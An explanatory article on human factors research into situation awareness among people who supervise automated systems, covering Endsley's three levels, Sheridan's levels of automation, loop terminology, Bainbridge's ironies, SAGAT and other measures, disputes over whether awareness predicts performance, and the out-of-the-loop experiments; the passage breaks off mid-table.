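# Situation Awareness of People Who Supervise Automated Systems, and How High Automation Erodes It

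## What situation awareness is and what a supervisor of automation does

Situation awareness is a person's current knowledge of what is happening around them, what it means for their goals and what will happen next. The term took hold among military pilots. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, now apply it to air traffic controllers, power-plant crews, drivers and soldiers at weapon consoles. It matters most in jobs where a machine does the task and a person supervises it. The supervisor needs situation awareness to notice errors and step in, but people who hand a task to a machine often lose that awareness.

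### The three levels

Most researchers use the definition of situation awareness that Mica Endsley, an American engineer, gave in her 1995 paper *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. She divides it into perceiving the elements of the environment within some span of time and space (level 1), comprehending what they mean (level 2) and projecting their state into the near future (level 3). *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army primer on the people who run automated air defences, uses the same three levels.

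An operator has orders to protect an airfield and leave civilian aircraft alone. When a new track appears on her radar screen, she reaches level 1 of situation awareness by taking in its position, speed and altitude. At level 2, she concludes that it is probably a passenger flight that took off a few minutes ago, because it is climbing inside a corridor that airliners use. That conclusion depends on her orders as much as on the radar, because the same climb would mean something different to a controller who has to space out departures. At level 3, she forecasts that the aircraft will pass overhead in four minutes, still climbing. If it turns and dives at the airfield before then, she will know she misread it.

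Each level can fail on its own. She might misread the altitude, or read it correctly but not know about the corridor. Or she might know that the aircraft is an airliner but not work out that in four minutes it will cross the path of a missile she is about to fire at another target.

Endsley also distinguishes awareness from the decision that follows it. An operator who understands the situation can still choose badly because her orders are bad, and one who doesn't understand it can get lucky. Some researchers therefore test awareness directly instead of inferring it from results. For example, in a technique called SAGAT, they freeze a simulation and question the operator.

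### How people build it

Nobody can look at everything on a crowded screen, so goals direct attention. The operator's job is to protect an airfield, so she looks first at whatever is close, fast or inbound. An alarm or an odd speed can also catch her eye and change her goal.

Numbers on a screen mean little to a person without a mental model, which is a stored understanding of how a process works, including how an input becomes an output. Hers covers how airliners climb, where the corridors run, how an attacking pilot would fly and what errors the radar tends to make. She uses it to identify an airliner from three numbers and then to forecast what the airliner will do.

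She gets the rest of her picture from her own actions. When she queries the track's transponder or phones the neighbouring unit about it, the answer confirms or contradicts what she thought. Hawley and colleagues emphasize this part. They describe situation awareness as the product of a coherent set of tasks and meaningful participation in the process, and they consider it necessary for stepping in effectively. They also cite research finding that highly skilled people maintain their awareness with less effort and rebuild it faster after an interruption. So a veteran can be less involved in the work than a novice can, which raises the question of how anyone becomes a veteran once the machine does the work.

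### Awareness of the world and awareness of the machine

The operator has to keep track of her own equipment as well as the aircraft. Mode awareness is knowing which mode the automation is in and what it will do in that mode. Suppose her console has a manual mode, in which nothing launches without her, and an automatic mode, in which the computer fires at any track it classes as hostile. The three levels apply here. She sees that the mode light reads "automatic", understands that no request for approval will appear before a launch, and foresees that a missile will launch within seconds if a track's label changes to "hostile".

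An operator can have one of these two kinds of knowledge without the other. An operator who correctly identifies the airliner but is wrong about the system's mode still puts the airliner in danger. Another may know the mode but accept the computer's incorrect label for an aircraft.

### What situation awareness is not

Attention, workload, trust and mental models all affect situation awareness and are easily mistaken for it. Suppose the operator is closely watching a fast track in the north, so her attention is high. She is also answering three radio channels and sorting twenty other tracks, so her workload is high. She trusts the computer's labels, and she can explain both how airliners fly and how the computer classifies them, so her mental model is excellent. Yet she has almost no awareness of what matters most, which is that the airliner has left its corridor to avoid a storm and is now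 heading for the airfield.

In this example, situation awareness is the supervisor's knowledge of the aircraft in her sky at this minute, which goes out of date as soon as they move. Her mental model is the general knowledge she carries from shift to shift. Her attention is what she is focusing on, which here is the wrong track. Workload is the demand on her. A heavy workload may leave her no time to look around, and a very light one can be just as bad because she gets bored. Trust is her attitude towards the machine.

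Two habits, complacency and automation bias, cause much of supervisors' loss of situation awareness. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. Someone who seldom checks a machine that almost never fails may be behaving sensibly, so infrequent checking doesn't prove complacency unless we know how much checking the machine needed. Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of looking for evidence oneself. An operator shows this bias by firing because the label reads "hostile", or by ignoring a diving aircraft because no alarm went off. Hawley and colleagues, drawing on work by Mosier and Skitka, link the bias to paying less attention to sources that contradict the machine.

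Making operators more distrustful doesn't cure either habit. In the research the same primer reviews, trust returned slowly after a failure, and an operator who distrusts a good system won't benefit from its help. Lee and See, whose 2004 paper the primer cites, argue that designers should aim for appropriate trust, and that operators should learn how reliable the system is, why it fails and in which situations.

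### Supervisory control

An operator who works this way is doing supervisory control, which means she sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when needed, instead of doing the task by hand. The idea comes largely from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and it began with a problem in space flight. Commands take minutes or hours to reach a distant spacecraft, so nobody on the ground can steer it in real time. Sheridan proposed that a computer on board handle moment-to-moment control while people on the ground make the larger decisions.

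In his general scheme, two computers stand between the operator and the process. The operator gives commands to the first computer and gets advice from it. The first computer passes instructions to the second, which runs the process, and in normal operation she never uses the second directly. The equipment therefore selects and arranges nearly everything she knows about the process before it reaches her.

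Sheridan lists five tasks that remain for the person, and each has a counterpart in air defence. The operator plans by deciding what to protect and under which rules. She teaches the computer by entering the corridors and the criteria for a hostile track. She monitors the automatic system as it runs. She intervenes to change its instructions or take over directly. Finally, she learns from what happened, which improves her mental model and the next plan. Sheridan draws these tasks as nested loops. Monitoring repeats continually, an intervention usually leads back to new instructions, and learning leads back to planning.

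Supervising automation differs from manual work and isn't obviously easier. Hawley and colleagues note that a supervisor often has less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch, since automated systems have more components. They also cite vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people struggled to keep watching a source for more than about half an hour when little was happening. They divide the problems of supervisory control into loss of situation awareness and decay of skill.

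### Ten levels, four stages and the degree of automation

"Automated" covers everything from cruise control to a factory without workers, so researchers needed a way to describe how much of a job the machine does. The best-known scale goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The table follows Sheridan's 1992 version, and its right-hand column applies each level to a supervisor.

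| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Does the whole task |
| 2 | Lists every possible action | Chooses from the full list and acts |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Chooses from the short list and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one action | Follows the recommendation or ignores it |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation after approval | Approves or refuses |
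| 6 | Carries it out after a short delay unless vetoed | Vetoes in time or lets it go ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Finds out afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request | Finds out by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its program calls for it | May never find out |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person | Nothing |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for a supervisor who has lost track of events. If she is confused and does nothing, the system will not launch a missile at level 5 but will at level 6. From level 7 upwards she has no say before the launch, and the levels differ only in how much, if anything, she hears about it afterwards.

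A single scale has trouble with real equipment, though. Take a radar computer that classifies every track by itself and leaves firing entirely to the operator. It sits near the top of the scale for classifying and at the bottom for firing, and an average of the two would describe neither. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with this in a paper of 2000 by splitting the work into four stages, which follow the way a person handles information:

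1. Information acquisition: the radar sweeps the sky and filters out birds and clutter.
2. Information analysis: the computer combines altitude, position and transponder code into a label such as "probably civilian".
3. Decision and action selection: the computer recommends holding fire or engaging.
4. Action implementation: the launcher turns and fires.

Each stage can have its own level of automation. Hawley and colleagues summarise the paper as advising designers to keep people actively involved even where a fully automatic system would, in theory, perform better. When designers set the level for a function, they should weigh how reliable the automation is, how much damage a failure would do, and the likely effects on workload, awareness, complacency and skill.

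The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, taking stages and levels together. All else equal, it rises when the machine has a higher level of authority at any stage, or when automation extends to a later stage in the chain from sensing to acting. If two consoles label tracks equally well but only one also recommends whether to fire, that one has the higher degree of automation.

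This definition only produces a ranking, so it can't show that one console is twice as automated as another. It can't even rank some pairs, because it doesn't specify how to weigh stages against levels. For example, one console might label every track by itself but never give advice, while another helps only a little with labels but then recommends a target. A ranking is still enough for many experiments, including those on the lumberjack effect, the claim that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the machine works and worsens it when the machine fails.

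A more basic doubt is whether models built on stages of human information processing describe what operators of complex systems really do. Jamieson and Skraaning share this doubt with Kaber, a fellow researcher, in their reply to his comments. They want the field to move away from constrained, artificial tasks and towards the problems that designers of real systems face. The four stages are useful for describing what a machine does, but using them to predict an operator's awareness assumes that her mind works through at least roughly the same stages, which may not be true.

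### In, on and out of the loop

The loop in these phrases comes from control engineering. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the reading with a target, an actuator makes a change, and the sensor measures again. Hawley and colleagues describe air defence as a closed loop with people inside it. The operator reads the display, decides and works the controls, the equipment changes something outside, and the display shows the result. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of loop language in writing about AI, cites a drawing by Sheridan and colleagues as possibly one of the earliest examples. The drawing shows a machine's loop of sensor, controller and actuator, extended to include a person who can monitor, operate or reprogram the machine.

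In current usage, a human is "in the loop" when the machine acts only after a person approves, as at level 5 of Sheridan's scale. A human is "on the loop" when the machine acts unless a person stops it, as at level 6. The term can also cover higher levels, as long as the person can still intervene before the harm is done. Wilson and colleagues find "on the loop" in research on military, aviation and vehicle systems, where growing automation and the wish to eliminate human error gave people a reason to describe an operator who could intervene but didn't have to.

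In human factors research, "out of the loop" describes a supervisor who has lost track of the task or the automation and is therefore slow or unable to take over. Some writers on weapons instead use it as the third term in the series, for a machine that nobody can stop. Wilson and colleagues explain the difference by separating a control loop, which carries commands, from an information loop, which carries knowledge. When Endsley and Kiris wrote about out-of-the-loop performance in 1995, they mainly meant the information loop.

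So the same operator can be in the loop by authority and out of it by knowledge. This happens if she approves forty recommendations in a row without knowing what is happening in the sky. Nothing fires without her approval, but requiring that approval doesn't ensure that she understands the situation when she gives it.

Wilson and colleagues want people to use the loop metaphor much more sparingly. They argue that most AI decision systems contain no loop, because the outcome doesn't routinely flow back to where the information came from, and that casually mentioning a human in the loop makes a system sound safer than anyone has shown it to be. The first objection applies only partly to air defence, because a launch changes what the radar detects next, but the second applies fully. Wilson and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations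 of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision tasks. The review measured the quality of results, not how much people knew, so it provides little direct evidence about awareness, but it is a reason not to assume that an approval step must help.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the underlying argument in 1983 in a short paper, "Ironies of Automation". A designer who regards people as slow and unreliable automates everything possible and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are often the hardest, and the designer did not choose them to suit a person or to fit together. Hawley and colleagues describe the same outcome when designers let the machine do everything it can. People keep the functions that were too difficult or too expensive to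 automate, and these may not add up to a job that anyone can form a sensible mental model of.

Two of the leftover tasks are monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that the monitoring task is close to incoherent, because the designer installs a machine that supposedly controls the process better than a person does, then asks a person to check that it is controlling the process correctly. The operator needs expertise and suitable displays to know what correct behaviour looks like. Automation can also mask a fault. A controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault holds the readings steady, so the operator sees nothing wrong until the controller can no longer compensate and it is too late. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously rather than decline gradually, even though gradual decline is usually considered a virtue in human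 workers.

Taking over from automation requires skill, and operators get less practice at that skill when the machine does the work. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, divided operators' work into smooth routines that need no conscious thought, tasks that follow a stored rule, and reasoning from knowledge when no rule fits. Automation takes over the routines and many of the rule-based tasks, leaving the person with the cases that no rule covers. In 2005, Hawley and colleagues still treated those cases as human territory almost by definition. Machines can now handle considerably more of them, but Bainbridge's point still applies to whatever is left to the person. An operator who classified tracks by hand every day would have seen thousands of ordinary airliners, so a strange one would stand out. An operator who reads the computer's labels instead has hardly practised on even the easy tracks,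 yet she has to classify the difficult ones that the computer can't.

Bainbridge thought that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and she wondered how the next generation would acquire those skills. She argued from industrial experience, not from an experiment, and Hawley and colleagues admit that many conclusions in this field are rules of thumb. They recommend the usual remedy, regular practice in a simulator, but caution that trainers can't simulate a fault nobody has thought of.

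## How situation awareness is measured, and whether it predicts performance

Researchers can't observe an operator's situation awareness directly, so they estimate it by questioning her, asking her to rate herself, having an expert watch her, or recording signals from her body. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews that cover at least 477 studies, lists 38 tools of these four kinds. SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, is the most thoroughly tested. Researchers disagree about whether operators who score well on such tests also do their jobs better.

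### SAGAT step by step

Mica Endsley developed SAGAT in the 1980s and used it mostly in fighter simulations. She describes the procedure in her chapter of the conference proceedings *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995).

The researcher starts with the operator's goals, then works out which decisions they require and what the operator must know to make them. For example, an operator protecting an airfield has to decide which tracks are hostile, so she needs to know each track's height and speed (level 1), whether it is behaving like an airliner (level 2) and where it will be in a few minutes (level 3). The researcher turns each of these into a question. The operator then practises on three to five freezes to learn how the test works before she takes it.

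The simulation stops at a random moment and the screens go blank. The operator answers a random selection of the questions without talking to anyone, guessing when she is unsure. The simulation resumes after a fixed time, often two minutes. Endsley avoids stopping the simulation in the first three to five minutes because the operator needs time to build a picture of the situation.

Random timing stops operators from preparing for a freeze. The questions are also chosen at random, so that operators don't attend only to what they expect to be asked about. If a researcher testing a new corridor display asked only about corridors, operators would watch the corridors and neglect the rest of the sky. Their scores would rise, but only because they had shifted their attention.

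The researcher scores the answers by comparing them with the simulator's record of the true state. Some answers aren't in that record, such as which track is most likely to attack, so an expert who can see everything supplies them. An answer within a set tolerance counts as right, and a blank counts as wrong. The table shows one freeze, with invented numbers and tolerances of 500 feet for height and 30 knots for speed.

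| Question | Level | Her answer | True state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How high is track 12? | 1 | 9,000 feet | 9,400 feet | Right |
| How fast is track 7? | 1 | 500 knots | 510 knots | Right |
| Which track is likeliest to attack? | 2 | Track 7 | Track 7 | Right |
| Which tracks are inside the airliner corridor? | 2 | 12 and 15 | 12 only | Wrong |
| Which track will pass over the airfield first? | 3 | Track 7 | Track 15 | Wrong |
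| How high will track 15 be in two minutes? | 3 | No answer | 14,000 feet | Wrong |

She got three out of six, but it is more useful to know which three she missed. She reads her screen accurately and is right about the attacker. She has missed that track 15, an airliner, has left its corridor and will soon be overhead. Showing the heights in larger type wouldn't help her, but a display that marked departures from the corridor might.

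One freeze provides far too little data to judge a display, and Endsley has usually collected 30 to 60 answers to each question for each design. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that operators get the corridor question right 24 times out of 40 on the old display and 32 times out of 40 on a new one. If the displays were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. With 60 answers per display and the same percentages, chance would produce it about one time in sixty. Both figures assume that the answers are independent, which they aren't if the same few operators give all of them.

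Freezing a simulation to ask questions may change how people behave in it. Endsley tested this with six experienced former fighter pilots in 90 simulated air battles. The pilots expected no freeze in a third of the battles, expected one that never came in another third, and got one in the rest. Their kills and losses didn't differ significantly among the three conditions. But a test with six pilots could easily miss a modest effect, and it measured performance, not awareness. Sarter and Woods argued in 1995 that the questions may jog an operator's memory and change what she thinks is important. That could happen without changing the number of kills.

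The method also has to suit the job. In a chapter of Garland and Endsley's proceedings, Collier and Follesø describe SACRI, a version for nuclear control rooms, where trends matter more than exact values. Operators report whether each of 35 readings has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Collier and Follesø count false alarms as well as correct reports of change, because otherwise an operator who reported changes everywhere would score well. In one of their trials, the three better-qualified people out of six scored lower just after a frozen alarm list started updating again, possibly because the list gave them too much detail. The sample was very small, and researchers still disagree about how to measure awareness in nuclear operators.

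### Live questions, self-ratings and body signals

SAGAT blanks the screens, so critics complain that it tests memory. An operator who has forgotten a track's speed but knows exactly where to find it is arguably aware enough. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) allows for this by keeping the screens on while the task continues. After the operator signals that she is ready, she receives a question, and the researcher times her answer. A fast answer suggests that she knew it or knew where to look.

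With the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), an operator can put off a question until a quiet moment, so the method tends to miss the times when she is most overloaded. Answering the questions also adds to her work. Endsley counted 15 studies that checked for side effects of SPAM, and six of them found worse performance or a heavier workload. None of the 11 studies that checked the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) found either effect.

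Self-ratings are the easiest measure to collect. With SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, the operator rates the demands on her attention (demand), the attention she had available (supply) and how well she understood the situation. The usual score is understanding minus the difference between demand and supply. If she rates understanding at 6, demand at 5 and supply at 4, her score is 6 − (5 − 4) = 5. A busier colleague who understood the situation equally well gets a lower score, so SART partly measures workload.

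A basic problem with self-ratings is that an operator who hasn't noticed a stray airliner doesn't know to rate her awareness lower. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, most studies that compared the SART self-rating scale with direct questions found no significant correlation. Self-ratings seem to track confidence instead, which is still useful to know because a supervisor who is confident but wrong has no reason to look again.

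None of these methods suits a real watch, where events can't be paused and the operator may have no time for questions. Researchers would therefore like to estimate awareness from physiological signals. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) used sensors to record brain activity, blood oxygen in the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweat in 31 people who ran a simulated cockpit for 24 minutes. (This Endsley is Tristan, not Mica.) They froze the simulation 12 times and asked 18 yes-or-no questions each time to score awareness, then built models to predict those scores from the sensor data.

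The researchers measured success with Q², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Their direct models reached 0.14 for level 1, 0.00 for level 2, 0.26 for level 3 and 0.36 for the total. Making a separate prediction from each sensor and combining them raised Q² to 0.41 for the total and 0.29 for level 2. When the researchers shuffled the scores so that they no longer matched the signals, the models did worse than guessing the average, so the signals apparently contain some information about the scores.

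Even these figures may overstate how well the models predict. Every participant appeared in both the training data and the test data, so the study doesn't show that a model would work on someone new. Each score was also an average over three neighbouring trials, so a test score could include some of the same answers as a training score. Smith and colleagues doubt that the predictions are good enough yet to use during operations.

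The choice of measure also matters in trials of military equipment, because the same console could pass or fail depending on whether testers use self-ratings or SAGAT. Situation awareness is a frequent requirement in these trials, but testers have no agreed way to measure it. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) calls for common standards.

### Do people with better awareness perform better?

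The most favourable evidence comes from Endsley's meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of results from 243 studies, published online in 2019. She first looked at sensitivity, meaning how often a measure picked up a difference in awareness that theory predicted, for example between novices and experts. SAGAT did so in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as she prescribes, and in 85.5% of all 152 SAGAT studies. SPAM did so in 64% of studies and other real-time questions in 73%. The 85.5% is the fairer figure to compare with SPAM's, because the SPAM studies were not filtered in the same way.

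She also reported that SAGAT and SPAM scores predict performance well, with average correlations of 0.46 and 0.41. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. By convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large.

In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) objected to how Endsley calculated those averages. She gave a paper the maximum score for predictiveness if any awareness measure in it had a statistically significant correlation with any performance measure. She then averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so.

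The first step makes success very likely. The typical study had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, a single test with 24 people has a 41% chance of being significant. With three independent tests, the chance that at least one is significant rises to 1 − 0.59³, or about 79%. Even if awareness had nothing to do with performance, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time.

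With 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to count as even nearly significant, so the correlations that pass the second step can't average less than that, whatever the true correlation is.

Bakdash and colleagues reanalyzed 38 of the 46 papers, using all 241 correlations that the papers reported in detail. The average correlation was 0.29, compared with Endsley's 0.46, and about 92% of the individual correlations were below Endsley's average. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 of the papers mentioned another 139 results without giving usable numbers, usually because the results weren't significant.

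Endsley used the filter because not all awareness is relevant to every kind of performance. Knowing the fuel state, for example, may have no bearing on how many enemy aircraft a pilot shoots down. But a researcher has to decide what is relevant before seeing the results, and Endsley used the results to decide.

Bakdash and colleagues (2021) found a similar result in a larger search of the literature. They collected 678 correlations between awareness and performance from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness, and the average was 0.26. The plausible range for a single result ran from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings people with better awareness may do slightly worse. One possible reason is that building awareness takes time away from other work. In an early command-and-control experiment by Wellens, teams that took too long to build awareness left other work undone.

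*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis in the journal *Ergonomics*, pooled 265 results from 87 studies and also found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance. Of the seven factors it related to awareness, the type of task had the strongest association, so an average from studies of cockpits, cars and hospitals may not apply to a missile console.

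### What a correlation of 0.26 means for one operator

The square of the correlation, about 7% here, is the share of the variation in performance that goes along with variation in awareness. If awareness and performance scores both follow a bell curve, a commander who chooses the operator with the higher awareness score from a pair will pick the better performer about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Endsley's correlation of 0.46 would raise that to about 65%. Knowing an operator's awareness score narrows the margin of error in a forecast of her performance by only about 3%.

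So an awareness score is a poor way to certify an individual. It can still be useful for a whole force, because a small improvement in awareness across thousands of watches may prevent some disasters. But this works only if better awareness causes better performance, which these correlations can't show. The correlations could also arise because talented operators both know more and act better, or because operators who make mistakes are too busy fixing them to keep track of the situation.

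The true correlation may also be stronger than 0.26, because noise in either measurement weakens the observed correlation. For example, if the awareness test had a reliability of 0.5 and the performance measure 0.7 (invented values, on a scale where 1 is perfect), an observed 0.26 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.44. There is little evidence on SAGAT's reliability, so nobody knows how large this correction should be.

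The relationship between situation awareness and performance may also be curved. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021), in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, studied 39 F/A-18 pilots who flew simulated battles in groups of four. Groups with more accurate awareness did better on some measures, but each further gain in accuracy helped less. An ordinary correlation understates the strength of a relationship like this, especially among experts who are mostly on the flat part of the curve. The pilots answered the questions after the battle, when they knew how it had gone, which could have influenced their answers.

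Luck also affects how well teams perform, so Mansikka and colleagues want to measure awareness separately to help trainers tell competent teams from lucky ones.

### Does "lost awareness" explain an accident?

After an accident, investigators usually have only the outcome to go on, without the awareness score that an experiment provides. John Flach, an American psychologist, warned in 1995 that this invites circular reasoning. Investigators infer from a crew's error that the crew had lost awareness, and then use that loss of awareness to explain the error. Charles Billings made the same point in his commentary in Garland and Endsley's proceedings, where he advised against using situation awareness to explain an error.

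Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) extended the complaint in *Human factors and folk models*. They use "folk model" for an idea that sounds like an explanation but only replaces one label with another, instead of breaking a large concept into measurable parts. They argue that such ideas are also impossible to prove wrong, and that people easily apply them to situations they were never meant for. Their main example is complacency, but they criticize situation awareness too. Saying "she lost situation awareness" adds nothing to "she didn't notice the airliner", and it may end the inquiry before anyone asks why she didn't notice.

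The label is tempting in hindsight, because an investigator who knows which of the hundred tracks on the screen mattered finds the operator's failure to look at it inexplicable. *Perspectives on Human Error* gives an example from 1947, when investigators of American military crashes kept blaming pilots. They could show that the aircraft was flyable, that other pilots flew it successfully and that the necessary data had been available in the cockpit. Paul Fitts and Richard Jones studied how pilots used the cockpit and found that its design systematically led them to misread instruments and misuse controls. The data were somewhere on the panel, but a pilot in trouble could not necessarily find and interpret them in time.

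Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended the concept of situation awareness in 2008. They argued that awareness differs from performance and can be measured separately, because researchers can compare it with the true state of the world. A supervisor may perform perfectly while the automation works, even if she has little idea of what is going on. Her poor awareness shows in her performance only when something unexpected happens. The distinction also affects the remedy, since an operator who misread the situation needs a better display, while one who read it correctly but chose badly needs help with the decision.

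Endsley's 2015 reply relies on her distinction between awareness and the decision that follows it. In her theory, good awareness makes good performance more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so one aware operator who fails doesn't refute the theory. Wickens has also cited the concept's growing use as evidence of its worth, but this argument is weak because a folk model would be popular too.

These replies work for experiments, where SAGAT gives a score that doesn't depend on the outcome. Researchers can also disprove a claim about the average. Bakdash and colleagues more or less did so when they counted all the results and found a weaker link between awareness and performance than the theory had led people to expect. But the replies don't work for an accident report that infers lost awareness from the crash itself, because there is no separate measurement of awareness.

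To avoid circularity, researchers have to measure awareness before anyone knows the outcome, using questions and correct answers settled in advance. They must also say beforehand which answers should predict which actions, and then report every result. They might predict, for instance, that operators who get the corridor question wrong will be slower to stop a launch against the airliner three minutes later. If those operators are just as fast, the prediction has failed. To show that awareness causes the difference, researchers would have to raise it in a randomly chosen half of the operators, without otherwise making the task easier, and see whether those operators stop more launches.

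An accident investigator can't test a crew's awareness after a crash, but can ask whether the crew had the information it needed, which is more useful than asking whether it lost awareness. Billings, borrowing a distinction from Richard Pew, separates what an operator knew from what a perfect observer could have known with the information available at that moment. If well-trained operators using the same display regularly fall short of that observer, the problem lies in the display or the training. If even the perfect observer would have missed an airliner, the equipment didn't give the operator the information she needed to notice it.

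## The 1995 navigation experiment: why passive supervisors recover slowly

Unlike an accident investigator, an experimenter can measure people's awareness and make the machine fail on purpose. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris did this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their participants worked on a navigation task with a simulated expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision. When the expert system failed, participants who had let it decide for them took longer to make decisions on their own.

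### The task and the failure

Endsley and Kiris had already used a task of this kind in *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft* (1993), where they gave pilots and students short written problems about driving. In one, a driver at the edge of a town has to choose between three roads. She is running late and can afford only four gallons of fuel.

| Road | Fuel | Time | Expert system's probability |
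|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 4.2 gallons | 2 h 10 min | 25% |
| Two-lane highway | 3.2 gallons | 2 h 30 min | 63% |
| One-lane main road | 3.0 gallons | 3 h 5 min | 12% |

Without the last column, the driver has to notice that the freeway needs more fuel than she can buy, and then that the highway is the faster of the other two roads. If the table includes that column, she can choose the road with the highest percentage without working out why it is best. She may remember every figure in the table (level 1) but not understand what the figures mean for someone who is late and short of fuel (level 2).

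The 1995 experiment compared five levels of control, from working without help to full automation. At the three levels in between, the person could still choose, approve or veto. The five levels correspond roughly to levels 1, 4, 5, 6 and 10 on Sheridan's scale.

Automation lowered people's comprehension but not their grasp of the basic data. After the expert system failed, low awareness coincided with slow decisions. Both problems were worst under full automation and milder at the intermediate levels, where people still had some part in the decision.

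A slow decision can still be a good one, and a driver choosing a road can take a while to think. But an air defence operator whose computer fails might have less than a minute to work out what forty tracks mean.

### Three possible causes

*Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley's slides for a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society in 2000, lists three ways in which automation can reduce people's awareness. They may monitor less carefully, they may process information passively, and the automation may change the feedback they get.

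Poor monitoring should damage level 1 awareness first, because nobody can take in a reading she hasn't looked at. Changed feedback can hide a problem even from someone who is looking, as Bainbridge warned. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose pilot didn't notice a failing engine because the autopilot kept compensating for it. When the autopilot no longer could, the aircraft fell thousands of feet. Passive processing has a subtler effect. A person who receives a recommended road can read the same figures as someone who has to choose one, but skip comparing them with her goals.

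Accidents usually involve more than one of these causes. Endsley uses the example of an airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, which their map labeled R. They entered R into the flight computer, which had a different beacon near Bogotá stored under that letter, and the aircraft turned away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice, then spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened while the aircraft continued to descend. They monitored poorly because they were busy with other tasks, and they lacked feedback about the mountains because the computer's display showed no terrain. It is hard to say how much of the delay came from passivity.

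The navigation experiment better separates the possible causes of slow recovery. Participants kept track of the basic data, so they probably hadn't stopped paying attention. Changed feedback is also an unlikely cause, because a route-planning problem has no engine noise or control forces for automation to remove. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was most likely responsible.

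This argument by elimination rules out inattention more convincingly than it establishes passivity, because nobody observed how participants processed the information. The questions about level 1 awareness could also have been too easy to reveal a loss.

The decision times are also hard to interpret. When the expert system failed, people who had been working by hand carried on, but people under full automation had to start a job they hadn't been doing. They were probably surprised and out of practice, and either could slow a decision even if their awareness was perfect. To separate these effects from passivity, researchers could have one group make the choices while another watches a recording of those choices on the same screens, then warn both groups before giving them the next problem. If the watchers were still slower and had poorer comprehension, passivity would be the most likely reason.

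The experiment suggests that a supervisor can keep looking at the right things and still lose her understanding of them. It does not show that inattention is a minor problem in real control rooms, because a laboratory session is too short to reproduce an uneventful night shift.

*The Impact of Automation Assisted Aircraft Separation on Situation Awareness*, a study by researchers at NASA and California State University Long Beach, provides some support from professionals. Commercial pilots had better awareness when they solved conflicts between aircraft by hand or together with the automation than when the automation solved them alone.

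### Ten levels of control and a different result

The milder losses at intermediate levels of automation suggested automating only part of the job and leaving the person enough of it to stay involved. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), research on levels of automation has focused mainly on reducing the risks of out-of-the-loop performance.

Endsley and the engineer David Kaber tested the remedy with a faster task. Thirty students watched coloured boxes of different sizes move towards the centre of a screen. They earned points for eliminating a box before it reached the centre and lost points if it got there. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute runs. In two runs, the automation failed three times, leaving the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the researchers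 froze the screen three times and asked SAGAT questions.

Kaber and Endsley split the job into monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, then combined these into ten levels of automation. The person monitored alone at the first level, the computer monitored alone at the last, and they shared the monitoring at the levels in between. The table shows how the other three tasks were divided at each level, along with the results that stood out.

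| Level | Generates options | Selects | Carries out | Notable results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Most boxes missed |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both | Many boxes dealt with |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer | Many boxes dealt with, poor recovery |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both | Fewer dealt with than at 2 and 3 |
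| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer | Fewer dealt with than at 2 and 3 |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Fewer dealt with than at 2 and 3, better comprehension |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer | Fewest boxes missed, with 8 |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Fewest boxes missed, with 7; better comprehension, poor recovery |
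| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better comprehension |
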